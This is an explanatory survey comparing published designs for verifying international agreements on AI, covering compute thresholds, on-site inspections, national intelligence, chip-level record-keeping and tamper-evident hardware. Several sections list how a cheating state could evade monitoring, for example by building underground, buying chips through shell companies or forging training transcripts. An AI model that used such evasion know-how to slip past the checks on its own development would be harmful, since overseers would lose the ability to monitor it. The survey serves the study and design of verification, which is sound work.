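# Published designs for verifying international AI agreements, 2023–2026: a comparison

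## What an agreement on AI would need checked, and which designs are compared

Verification is how each party to an international agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Nuclear arms control has relied on it for decades, using inspectors at missile sites and seismic stations that detect underground tests. States have not yet accepted binding limits on the most capable AI systems, but since 2023 think tanks, governance research groups and academics have published full designs for checking such limits.

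Verification matters because a state that holds back its own AI development while a competitor continues in secret falls behind, and may not catch up. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to limit themselves at all if they cannot trust others to do the same. Shared dangers can still lead enemies to negotiate, as arms control showed, and they consider the dangers of AI comparably serious, since it could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build or escape human control. They write that lawmakers in both the United States and China already appear to be backing away from ambitious rules on large-scale AI, each side for fear of falling behind the other.

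Two roles recur in all the designs. The prover is the state or company under examination, and the verifier is the party that examines it. In an agreement between two powers each plays both parts, so each wants to see a great deal and show very little. A company's models, data and code are commercial secrets and may be military ones, and an inspector with free access could steal them. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, calls the usual answer structured transparency: the parties settle on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and withhold everything else. (Amodo is a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success.)

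*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an agreement into three parts: the rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms that show whether anyone has broken them. The designs compared here are mainly about the mechanisms. Even a perfect mechanism can't show whether a rule is a good one. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could prove that a model was trained with fewer than some number of operations, and the model could still be dangerous.

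### Training, inference and compute thresholds

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights by running enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both run on specialised processors called AI chips. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. A data centre with as much capacity as 10,000 H100s has 10,000 H100-equivalents, whatever hardware it contains.

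A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. The two connect simply:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number formats common in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousand chips reach the same total in 1,000 days, so a violator willing to wait can use a smaller and less visible facility.

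Many proposals write their rules around a compute threshold, an amount or rate of computation above which the agreement forbids, licenses or monitors an activity. Thresholds are practical because computation at this scale needs thousands of scarce physical chips that someone has to make, ship and house. But the compute needed for a given dangerous capability may fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis on this weakness, arguing that as the requirement falls, more actors become able to break the agreement and smaller facilities start to matter.

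### Four kinds of fact

Rules on AI turn on different kinds of fact, and a design that can establish one kind may be helpless with another.

Compute totals are the amounts of computation that a training run or a data centre has used. A verifier needs them to check a limit on the FLOP used to train a model. Chip location means where AI chips are and who holds them, which a verifier must know to check a rule that every AI chip must sit in a registered data centre. Workloads are what a set of chips is computing. A verifier must tell workloads apart to check an agreement that certain chips may serve users but may not train new models, which is one of Amodo's example claims. Model identity means which exact model, down to its weights, somebody trained or used to produce an output. A verifier needs to establish it to check a rule that companies may deploy only the version that passed agreed safety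 tests.

A power meter may show that a data centre ran at full load all month, but not what the computing was for. A verifier who knows that the chips were doing inference may still not know whether they ran the tested model or a more capable one. Even an exact record of compute totals covers only the chips that the verifier knows about.

### RAND's four questions

Baker and colleagues break verification into parts that are convenient for comparing the designs. They separate checking what the prover has declared from searching for what it has left out, and divide each of these tasks in two. They use "declare" to mean self-report, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential.

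| Question | What the prover declares, for example | What the verifier then does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Are declared uses reported accurately? | A developer reports a large model | Checks the data, code and computation that went into it |
| 1B. Do declared uses have the required properties? | A developer reports a large model | Checks the results of tests, for example on whether the model helps people build biological weapons |
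| 2A. Is all use of known data centres accounted for? | A data centre lists its large users and what they ran | Checks that the list omits nothing |
| 2B. Are there hidden data centres? | A state lists the large AI clusters on its territory | Checks that the list omits nothing |

A state that wanted to train a forbidden model could cheat under each heading. It could report the run as smaller than it was, or as something else (1A). It could report the run truthfully but falsify the safety tests (1B). It could use a data centre that inspectors already know about and not declare the run (2A), which is why 2A requires compute accounting, a check that declared workloads add up to all the computation the facility performed. Or it could use an undeclared site (2B), a category in which Baker and colleagues include large collections of chips spread over many places.

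Even perfect answers to 1A and 1B help little if the verifier cannot answer 2A and 2B, because the prover can move the forbidden work out of the verifier's sight. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem slightly differently, into keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keeping new chips from ending up outside the system, and finding existing chips outside it. The first task corresponds roughly to 1A, 1B and 2A, and the other two relate to 2B. When they sort existing proposals this way, they find that most of the attention goes to the monitored chips.

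Baker and colleagues analyze only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They drew on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and their paper has not been formally peer reviewed. They use the four questions to construct six layers of checks, each meant to give evidence of compliance even if other layers fail.

### Four tools

An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own identity, software or activity. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip, the chip uses the key to sign the statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A supplier who plants a back door, or an owner who extracts the key, can produce false statements with valid signatures.

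A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of data that commits the prover to that data without revealing it. The prover computes the fingerprint of a model's weights, for example, and gives it to the verifier. If the verifier later examines the weights under controlled conditions, a new fingerprint of them must match the first. A match rules out tampering after the commitment, but the prover may have committed to false data.

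A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing between machines. Large training runs split the work across many chips that must constantly exchange results, so the traffic contains evidence of what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe taps, vetted by both sides, whose records an analyst could compare with the declared workload.

Re-execution means rerunning part of a declared workload to check whether it gives the declared result. The verifier picks a part that the prover could not predict, so checking a small sample can deter large-scale fraud. The method has problems when rerunning an honestly declared workload gives slightly different numbers, as happens in inference, or when a prover has designed code and data to pass the test.

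The tools are stronger together. During a training run, the prover could commit to its code, data and intermediate weights while network taps fingerprint the traffic. The verifier would later choose part of the run and repeat it on a small cluster that both sides have secured. The result would have to match both the commitments and the recorded traffic, so a cheating prover would have to falsify two independent records. Amodo is building a pilot of this general kind, with network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

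### The designs

This comparison treats a publication as a design if it combines several mechanisms to verify an agreement between states. It includes papers on a single device or protocol only where a larger design depends on them. Some work is hard to classify because research on monitoring functions built into or around the chip often starts as engineering and develops into a plan for a treaty.

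Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, apply a similar test. They include eight proposals that specify concrete measures in substantial detail and exclude those that discuss only institutions or introduce only one policy. The earliest is by Wasil and colleagues, from 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten date the other seven to 2025. These include the RAND paper and a report by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Two more are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): a catalogue of mechanisms by Scher and Thiergart, and a draft agreement by Scher and other colleagues. The remaining three, by Aguirre, by Miotti and colleagues, and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, are broader plans for restraining AI development that include verification as one component.

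Shavit's 2023 paper comes first in the list because it already combined tracking chips from the factory with re-executing training runs. The newest entry is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries to explore how far they could verify shared commitments on AI safety.

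| Date | Authors and institution | Agreement in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Shavit, Harvard University | Rules on large training runs |
| 2024 | Wasil and colleagues | Limits on training runs, and a ban on unauthorised data centres |
| 2025 | Scher and Thiergart, MIRI | Several possible restrictions on AI development and deployment |
| 2025 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | A worldwide means of pausing dangerous training by withholding compute |
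| 2025 | Aguirre, Future of Life Institute | Caps on the computation used to train and run AI |
| 2025 | Miotti and colleagues, ControlAI | A prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with licensing of lesser systems |
| July 2025 | Baker and colleagues, RAND | Rules on the models, data and code in large-scale AI development and deployment |
| 2025 | Harack and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | A range of agreements between states that distrust each other |
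| 2025 | Scher and colleagues, MIRI | A halt to dangerous AI development, led by the United States and China |
| November 2026 | Shih and colleagues, Safe AI Forum | Shared US–China commitments on AI safety |

The designs overlap heavily. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten sorted, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only three include re-running declared workloads, and four rely on verification mechanisms inside the chip. Much of the disagreement is about whether the simple measures are enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that they are, because inspectors who work beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question employees and examine the hardware by hand could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Baker and colleagues agree that measures based on people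 could give some assurance with little preparation, but they rate the effectiveness of these measures as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal they are.

### The political setting in late 2026

Politicians and companies took up the subject in 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Amodo). Washington and Beijing had agreed in May to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), and a first round had taken place by 24 September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and opening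 a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the understanding. In the official Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the account does not mention military AI (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in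 charge of military AI* (2026).

The published designs would be of limited help with that promise. Baker and colleagues list military limits among the rules their approach might serve, but it can establish only which models, data and code ran on large clusters of chips. None of the four kinds of fact would show whether an officer in a command post weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November, which might give a verifier more to measure, but KJZZ found no details of their content, their timing or how the two countries would apply them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

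## Designs built on inspections, declarations and national intelligence

Some designs begin with methods that states already use to check on one another: self-reported inventories, visits by inspectors, satellites, customs records and spies. These designs leave room for new technology that an agreement may also need, adding devices as engineers finish and test them.

### The nuclear record

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the fullest argument from precedent, comparing three families of agreements. Mauricio Baker wrote it at Stanford University and later led the RAND paper.

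In non-proliferation treaties, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. The most important is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Each member declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then measure the material on site, check the layout of the buildings and keep the facilities under surveillance. To find undeclared facilities, the agency relies on its own limited information and on tips from national intelligence services, and follows up with visits.

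The arms limitation treaties between Washington and Moscow capped missiles and other weapons that were ready for use. Under some treaties, each side watched the other by satellite, and presumably through spies. Under others, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two governments also declared the number, type and location of their weapons and sent inspectors to check each other's declarations. Verifying a nuclear test ban requires the least access. A network of about 300 stations picks up the acoustic waves and airborne particles from a test, and analysts work out where they came from.

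Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each family, and at most a few known attempts at serious violation, all of which the verifiers detected. These few cases are a limited test, and they exclude any violation that was never discovered. The weaker, earlier systems did fail. IAEA inspections originally focused on declared facilities, and inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was exposed or ended before it produced a bomb. Iraq came close to building one while inspectors were visiting the country. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and newer agreements called Additional Protocols let inspectors visit suspect sites much more readily. In RAND's terms, the early inspectors had a method for question 2A, the use of known facilities, but very little for 2B, the hidden ones.

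### What Baker carries over to AI

For AI, Baker considers only the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because getting them is the hardest step in making a bomb, and most designs for verifying AI agreements track advanced chips for a similar reason. But uranium and plutonium also emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track, while AI chips emit nothing comparable.

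Baker considers whether nuclear verification systems have overcome obstacles at least as large as each of those that negotiators would probably face. On secrecy, he argues that the location of a data centre is no more sensitive than what states have already disclosed. Nearly all have revealed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. On cost, his rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than states already accept for non-proliferation, provided that ordinary consumer chips cannot be used to evade the rules. On legal authority, he notes that each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. Non-proliferation inspectors started with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers opened their intermediate-range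 missiles to inspection before their long-range ones.

Baker concludes that verifying an AI treaty could be about as hard as tasks that nuclear inspectors have managed, if researchers and governments prepare for it. Researchers need to develop private, secure and affordable ways to check AI hardware that inspectors already have access to. Governments need to build an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal powers and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly when the political will arises. Without these preparations, he expects greater difficulties than in nuclear arms control.

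One weakness of the comparison is that Baker can take the precedent for each obstacle from a different treaty, whereas an AI agreement would face all the obstacles at once. Baker also expects states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority when he wrote. He thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

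Reforms could also come too late. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature more than twenty years before the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, but a state that broke an AI agreement might need only months. Baker's incomplete system is meant to shorten the delay by giving inspectors a legal basis and some experience before a crisis. But governments would have to grant flexible powers before they had the kind of scare that persuaded them in the nuclear case.

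### Ten methods, grouped by whose consent they need

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, August 2024) lists ten methods for detecting two kinds of violation: data centres that exceed agreed limits, and training runs that exceed a compute threshold or lack a licence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues drew on the literature and informal interviews with experts, and they present the list as an initial step, not a systematic survey. They want warnings to be reliable and to come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

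Five of the methods are national technical means, an arms control term for monitoring that a state can do without the other side's permission. Wasil and colleagues also suggest how a violator might evade each of them.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a violator might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Data centres and chip factories, from their appearance and heat | Build underground, or release the heat into a large body of water |
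| Whistleblowers | Secret sites or projects that insiders know about | Impose strict secrecy and keep the organisation small |
| Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests a large group of AI chips | Disguise the consumption, or build inside a power station |
| Customs data analysis | Unexplained imports of chips, equipment or raw materials | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |

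Governments have experience with all five. The IAEA uses satellite images to assess states' declarations and plan inspections. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks the buyers of American defence equipment before it grants a licence, before the goods leave and after they arrive. In the early 2010s, a bank's report of suspicious activity led investigators to an international bribery scheme and to the seizure of more than $100 million. These cases show that states can operate such methods at scale, but they are weaker evidence that the methods would work against a rival power. Foreign buyers accept Blue Lantern checks because they want American equipment, and a state that makes its own chips has no such reason to cooperate.

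Energy monitoring shows how rough the evidence can be. The verifier estimates how much electricity reached the chips and converts it:

estimated FLOP = energy used by the chips × FLOP per unit of energy

The second factor depends on the chip generation and on how efficiently the software uses the chip. If the verifier's estimate of this factor could be off by a factor of two in either direction, a run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, as in the previous section's example, could appear as anything from about 1.8 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agreement set its limit at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the verifier could not tell whether the prover had broken it. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Satellites also have limits. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10,000 H100-equivalents as a size at which remote detection is possible, but caution that the figure rests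 on a single analysis.

Three more methods depend on access that the suspected state must grant. Inspectors at a data centre would assess its size and check that it follows the agreed rules on hardware, safety and security. At a chip factory, they would check how many chips it makes and whether the chips conform to the agreement. At an AI company, they would interview staff, audit documents and the records of training runs, and possibly review code. Wasil and colleagues expect some states to see such visits as intruding on their sovereignty. They think a state's tolerance would depend on how tense its relations with the other states are and which dangers from AI worry it most.

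The remaining two methods need chipmakers' cooperation. In one, chips would automatically report their location, and in the other they would send a notice when used for an unauthorised purpose. Both may need further research, and nobody has established how well they would work against a determined opponent.

No single method on the list is foolproof, so Wasil and colleagues rely on combining methods so that one covers the gaps of another. But a capable state can combine its evasions too. If it made its own chips and installed them underground at a power station, it would weaken the satellite, customs and energy evidence together. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which experts play the violator and try to defeat a whole verification system, which would show how much protection the overlap gives.

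### Reports first, hardware later

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief from June 2025, takes a similar view of the order of work. It gives the judgement of independent scientists, not UN policy. The scientists list four routes to verification: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms in hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. They consider it possible, now or soon, to verify how much computing power a developer has, where it is, how the developer divides it between training and inference, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed agreed safety procedures. However, the techniques for examining what goes on inside a model are not yet reliable enough to convince an outsider.

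The board expects advanced on-chip verification to take a few years to develop and to reach enough of the world's chips. Verification would therefore have to begin with self-reporting, cryptographic audit trails, or both. In the one scheme the brief describes in detail, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. Airlines already run similar checks on passengers, as banks do on customers.

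This scheme works best when the developer rents its chips from a supplier with a reason to be honest. A company that owns its data centres has no outside supplier to check it, and a government that wants to cheat can order a domestic supplier to confirm false claims. A government could therefore use the scheme to learn a good deal about its own companies, but a rival government would still need some way to check the supplier. For that harder case the board looks to hardware, but it found experts deeply divided. Optimists thought tens of millions of dollars and two years would be enough to bring a mechanism to production at scale, while pessimists thought the task impossible.

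### Claims that two rivals could check

Shih and colleagues focus on verification between two states. Their paper, by twelve Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims.

For example, one of Baker's hypothetical rules requires a developer to stop training a large model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an objective test. The goal is to prevent the building of dangerous hacking tools. Inspectors cannot check that goal directly, but it can be translated into four claims by the developer. These are that a particular set of weights is the model in training, that evaluators ran the agreed test on exactly those weights, that the score was below the limit, and that training stopped if the score later reached the limit. The first two claims concern model identity, the third concerns a test result, and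 the fourth concerns workloads, so each needs its own evidence.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The same differences appear in other work. Oversight-based verification relies on people and institutions, such as the auditors in the UN board's brief. Proof-based verification relies on records and mathematics. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in August 2026, describes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptography that proves claims to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or data. Infrastructure-based verification relies on the chips and buildings themselves. One possibility in the UN board's brief is a neutral data centre that the parties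 build and guard together.

To check compliance with the cyberattack rule, an auditor could attend the test in person. A hash commitment could tie the score to one set of weights. An auditor who watched only the test would not know whether the developer resumed training afterwards, but monitoring the infrastructure could show this.

Shih and colleagues state that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry. They emphasize research and development that both sides can trust. Chinese officials would see a monitoring device designed only by American engineers as a possible spying tool, and American officials would be just as suspicious of one designed only by Chinese engineers. The UN board similarly says that engineers from several countries would have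 to audit the hardware and software before anyone could be confident that they contain no back doors. Joint research would let each side look for back doors before an agreement depended on the device.

IFP, a US think tank, recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents have no means of verification or enforcement, and are better understood as voluntary steps to reduce suspicion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

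### The case for starting with existing methods

That outlook strengthens the case for starting small. Governments that will not sign a treaty today can still register chips, train inspectors and test procedures where less is at stake. They would then have working institutions if a serious accident changed their minds, much as Baker recommends. If they waited for a secure monitoring chip, they would have no such institutions in the meantime, and on the pessimistic view that the UN board reports, the chip may never be built.

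*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could put in place in about a year to enforce its export controls. The checks cover whether chips remain where they should be, whether buyers and users are legitimate, and whether anyone uses the chips for prohibited purposes. Officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same mechanisms could help monitor a later international agreement. However, export checks follow chips from seller to buyer, so they would not let China monitor the chips that American companies use at home or let the United States monitor chips made and used in China.

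Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before technical limits do. Inspections are especially vulnerable to such disputes because they require a government to let foreigners into some of the country's most valuable private facilities.

### What an inspector can see

The main objection is that an inspector can count chips but cannot see what they compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that someone in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A rack of chips training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task in this respect, because a missile above the permitted number is itself a violation that an inspector can see.

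A chip count still has some value because it sets an upper limit on compute. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed together perform 10^19 operations a second, so they would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors return every three months to confirm the number of chips, no run that began after one visit could pass the threshold by the next. A site with 100,000 chips could reach it in under twelve days, so inspectors could no longer tell from the count whether the prover kept the rule.

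Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that data-centre inspections will probably need chips with some form of activity log to detect unauthorised training. The visits they propose to AI companies are a partial alternative, since interviews and documents may reveal what the hardware does not, but this depends on staff being willing to talk and on documents that have not been falsified. In Baker's design, chips record their own activity from the start. Inspectors would confirm that the monitoring mechanism is present and has not been tampered with, so his proposed preparations include research on how to check hardware.

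The UN board proposes starting with audit trails and improving the hardware over time. It notes that recent chips already offer confidential computing, which can run an agreed test on a secret model and release only the result. The board doubts that this protection would hold against every state's capabilities, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise considers it ready only for less sensitive work on a limited scale. Shih and colleagues treat oversight as one of three complementary approaches, so they do not rely on inspectors alone to establish everything.

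All of these replies, except interviews and documents, depend on the new technology that an early start was meant to avoid. The claim that verification can begin soon with familiar methods is therefore strongest for rules about things an inspector can see or count, such as a register of large data centres, a cap on the number of chips at each site or a ban on building new ones. To check a rule about what the chips may train, inspectors would need equipment that is still in development.

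## Designs that build the check into or around the chip

Every operation of a training run takes place inside the chips, and their memory holds the model's current weights, but an inspector standing beside them cannot see what they compute. Some designs therefore put the check in the chip itself or in a sealed unit around it. The earliest full version records evidence that inspectors collect later. A more ambitious one adds a second processor that checks the work as it happens and could stop it if the parties wished.

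### Shavit's record of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check whether large training runs follow rules, such as a limit on total FLOP, a ban on certain training data or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities. It assumes that the prover, the party being checked, will cheat only if it can still appear compliant, but may have government hackers to help it.

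A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces, called shards, and each chip holds an up-to-date shard throughout the run. At random moments, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, briefly pauses the chip's work and copies the shard into the prover's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash commitment to the shard and either stores it where only the firmware can write or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each snapshot.

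The verifier can learn almost nothing from a shard alone, since it is a list of millions or billions of numbers. The developer must therefore keep a training transcript, which contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights from various points in the run. Together, these almost completely determine how the weights develop, so a recorded shard should fit only the true transcript. For each recorded hash, the prover gives the verifier hashes of the matching transcript.

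The verifier then checks the transcript by partial re-execution. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and small hardware differences would make the two runs drift apart. Instead, the verifier picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W(i) and W(i+k), which are k training steps apart. A computer starts from W(i), trains on the declared data for k steps and arrives at W′(i+k). The segment passes if the distance between the two results is small:

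‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

Here ε allows for hardware noise. The check runs on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier learns whether the segment passed but never sees the weights or data. If the transcript passes, the same cluster can test whether the run obeyed the rules.

All this fails if the prover owns chips that the verifier doesn't know about, so Shavit's design also tracks chips from the factory and keeps a directory of their owners. Inspectors draw a random sample of chips from the directory. They confirm each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering, either in the data centre or at a neutral site that the owner ships the chips to. Remote reports would be cheaper, but a prover with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Hiding the damage from someone who later examines the chip would be much harder.

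### How many chips to inspect

One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so the inspectors need to find only one of the chips involved. Shavit gives the number they must sample in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

In this formula, p is the detection probability the verifier wants, H is the compute threshold in FLOP, and a is the FLOP one chip performs in a day. The prover owns C chips and spreads the run over T days. Each chip takes f snapshots a day on average, and the monitoring period lasts Tm days.

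Shavit projects that training a model with 280 billion weights would take 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. One H100 performs up to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run needs about 115,000 chip-days. Spread over a year, it would occupy 314 chips, or 0.314 per cent of the stock of a prover with 100,000 H100s. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it has at least one after 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.298 per cent chance of exposing the run. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors must sample log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.00298), or about 771 chips over the year, which is about 64 a month.

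| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year if the prover owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3, 2020) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM, 2022) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 (projected) | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 (projected) | Too few chips to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

The prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer. The chips are harder to find, but inspectors have more rounds in which to find them, and Shavit calculates that the probability of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

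The guarantee covers only runs that continue to at least 2H, twice the threshold. A snapshot taken before a run reaches H can't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. A verifier who wants to catch every run above H can enter H/2 in the formula instead, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

Shavit supposes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. Detecting the run within a month of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. But the number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's computing capacity and in inverse proportion to the size of the run. If the dangerous size fell to 10^24 FLOP, the same stock would need about 2,300 inspectors. The falling compute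 requirements that worry Koopmanschap and Barten would therefore increase the number of inspectors this design needs.

### What Shavit's design still lacks

The sampling calculation assumes that a verifier can recognise a forged transcript, and Shavit had no proven method for that. Shavit started from proof of learning, a 2021 technique that lets a developer show it trained a particular model. Researchers later produced forgeries that passed its original check. Shavit's design needs a stronger check, because here the forger knows the true transcript and may be a state willing to pay twice the cost of a training run to hide it.

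Shavit calls the missing method a proof of training transcript and defines it by three requirements. The verifier should accept an honest transcript with high probability. It should almost always reject a transcript whose data or settings differ substantially from the real ones, unless the prover uses at least F computing time on the forgery. The verifier's check should take at most J computing time. A good method would have a small J and an F large enough to make forgery impractical.

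If every run must start from weights that a known random generator produced, the prover cannot pass off one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. The prover could also commit to its data and settings before training, when it does not yet know which weights the chips will record. This is harder in online reinforcement learning, where a model generates new training data as it acts, so the prover has no fixed data to commit to. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

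Another gap is that scientists run climate models on the same hardware, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish such work from neural network training. Until someone finds one, the parties must exempt some chips, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the prover submits to monitoring. Even a small exemption could be serious, since one per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000, more than three times what the run in the example needs.

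### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would move much of the checking from inspectors and clusters to the hardware. David Dalrymple proposed the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes two main components.

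One design is a secure enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and its other parts. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign attestations. The circuit could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. According to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the study, verifying past work only requires that tampering leave traces, but a promise about future work also requires the chip to stop functioning. Otherwise, its owner could break the enclosure and keep using the chip without following the rules.

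The other component is the guarantee processor, a small computer that has a published design and sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor. It can read or block the data, or encrypt them so that only one other approved device can decrypt them. The verifier then does not have to trust the inner workings of the AI chip, which manufacturers usually keep secret. Engineers might build the processor by modifying the network interface controller, the part that connects the chips to the data centre's network.

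The processors produce a signed receipt for each piece of work. Suppose three devices contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^20 FLOP to training a model. Their processors add up the receipts and issue a statement that the model took less than 10^21 FLOP, without disclosing the exact figure or how the developer divided the work. To avoid counting anything twice, they trace each result back to the random weights from which training started. Receipts can also support compute accounting. If the receipts for all workloads and idle time add up to a facility's full capacity, and none belongs to a forbidden run, no such run took place on those chips.

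A prover might still bring in the results of undeclared computation by disguising them as training data. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem but think it is probably solvable.

### Rules that several states must sign

The parties could use the devices only to verify what a prover has done, or they could load rules for the guarantee processor to enforce. For example, the processor could block any training run above a compute threshold until the model passes a safety test.

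*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how such rules could be updated. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or groups of states, in every guarantee processor. The processor accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them. Each version expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, so owners cannot avoid stricter rules by not installing them. A device with expired rules locks or falls back on a basic set that permits only small or preapproved workloads.

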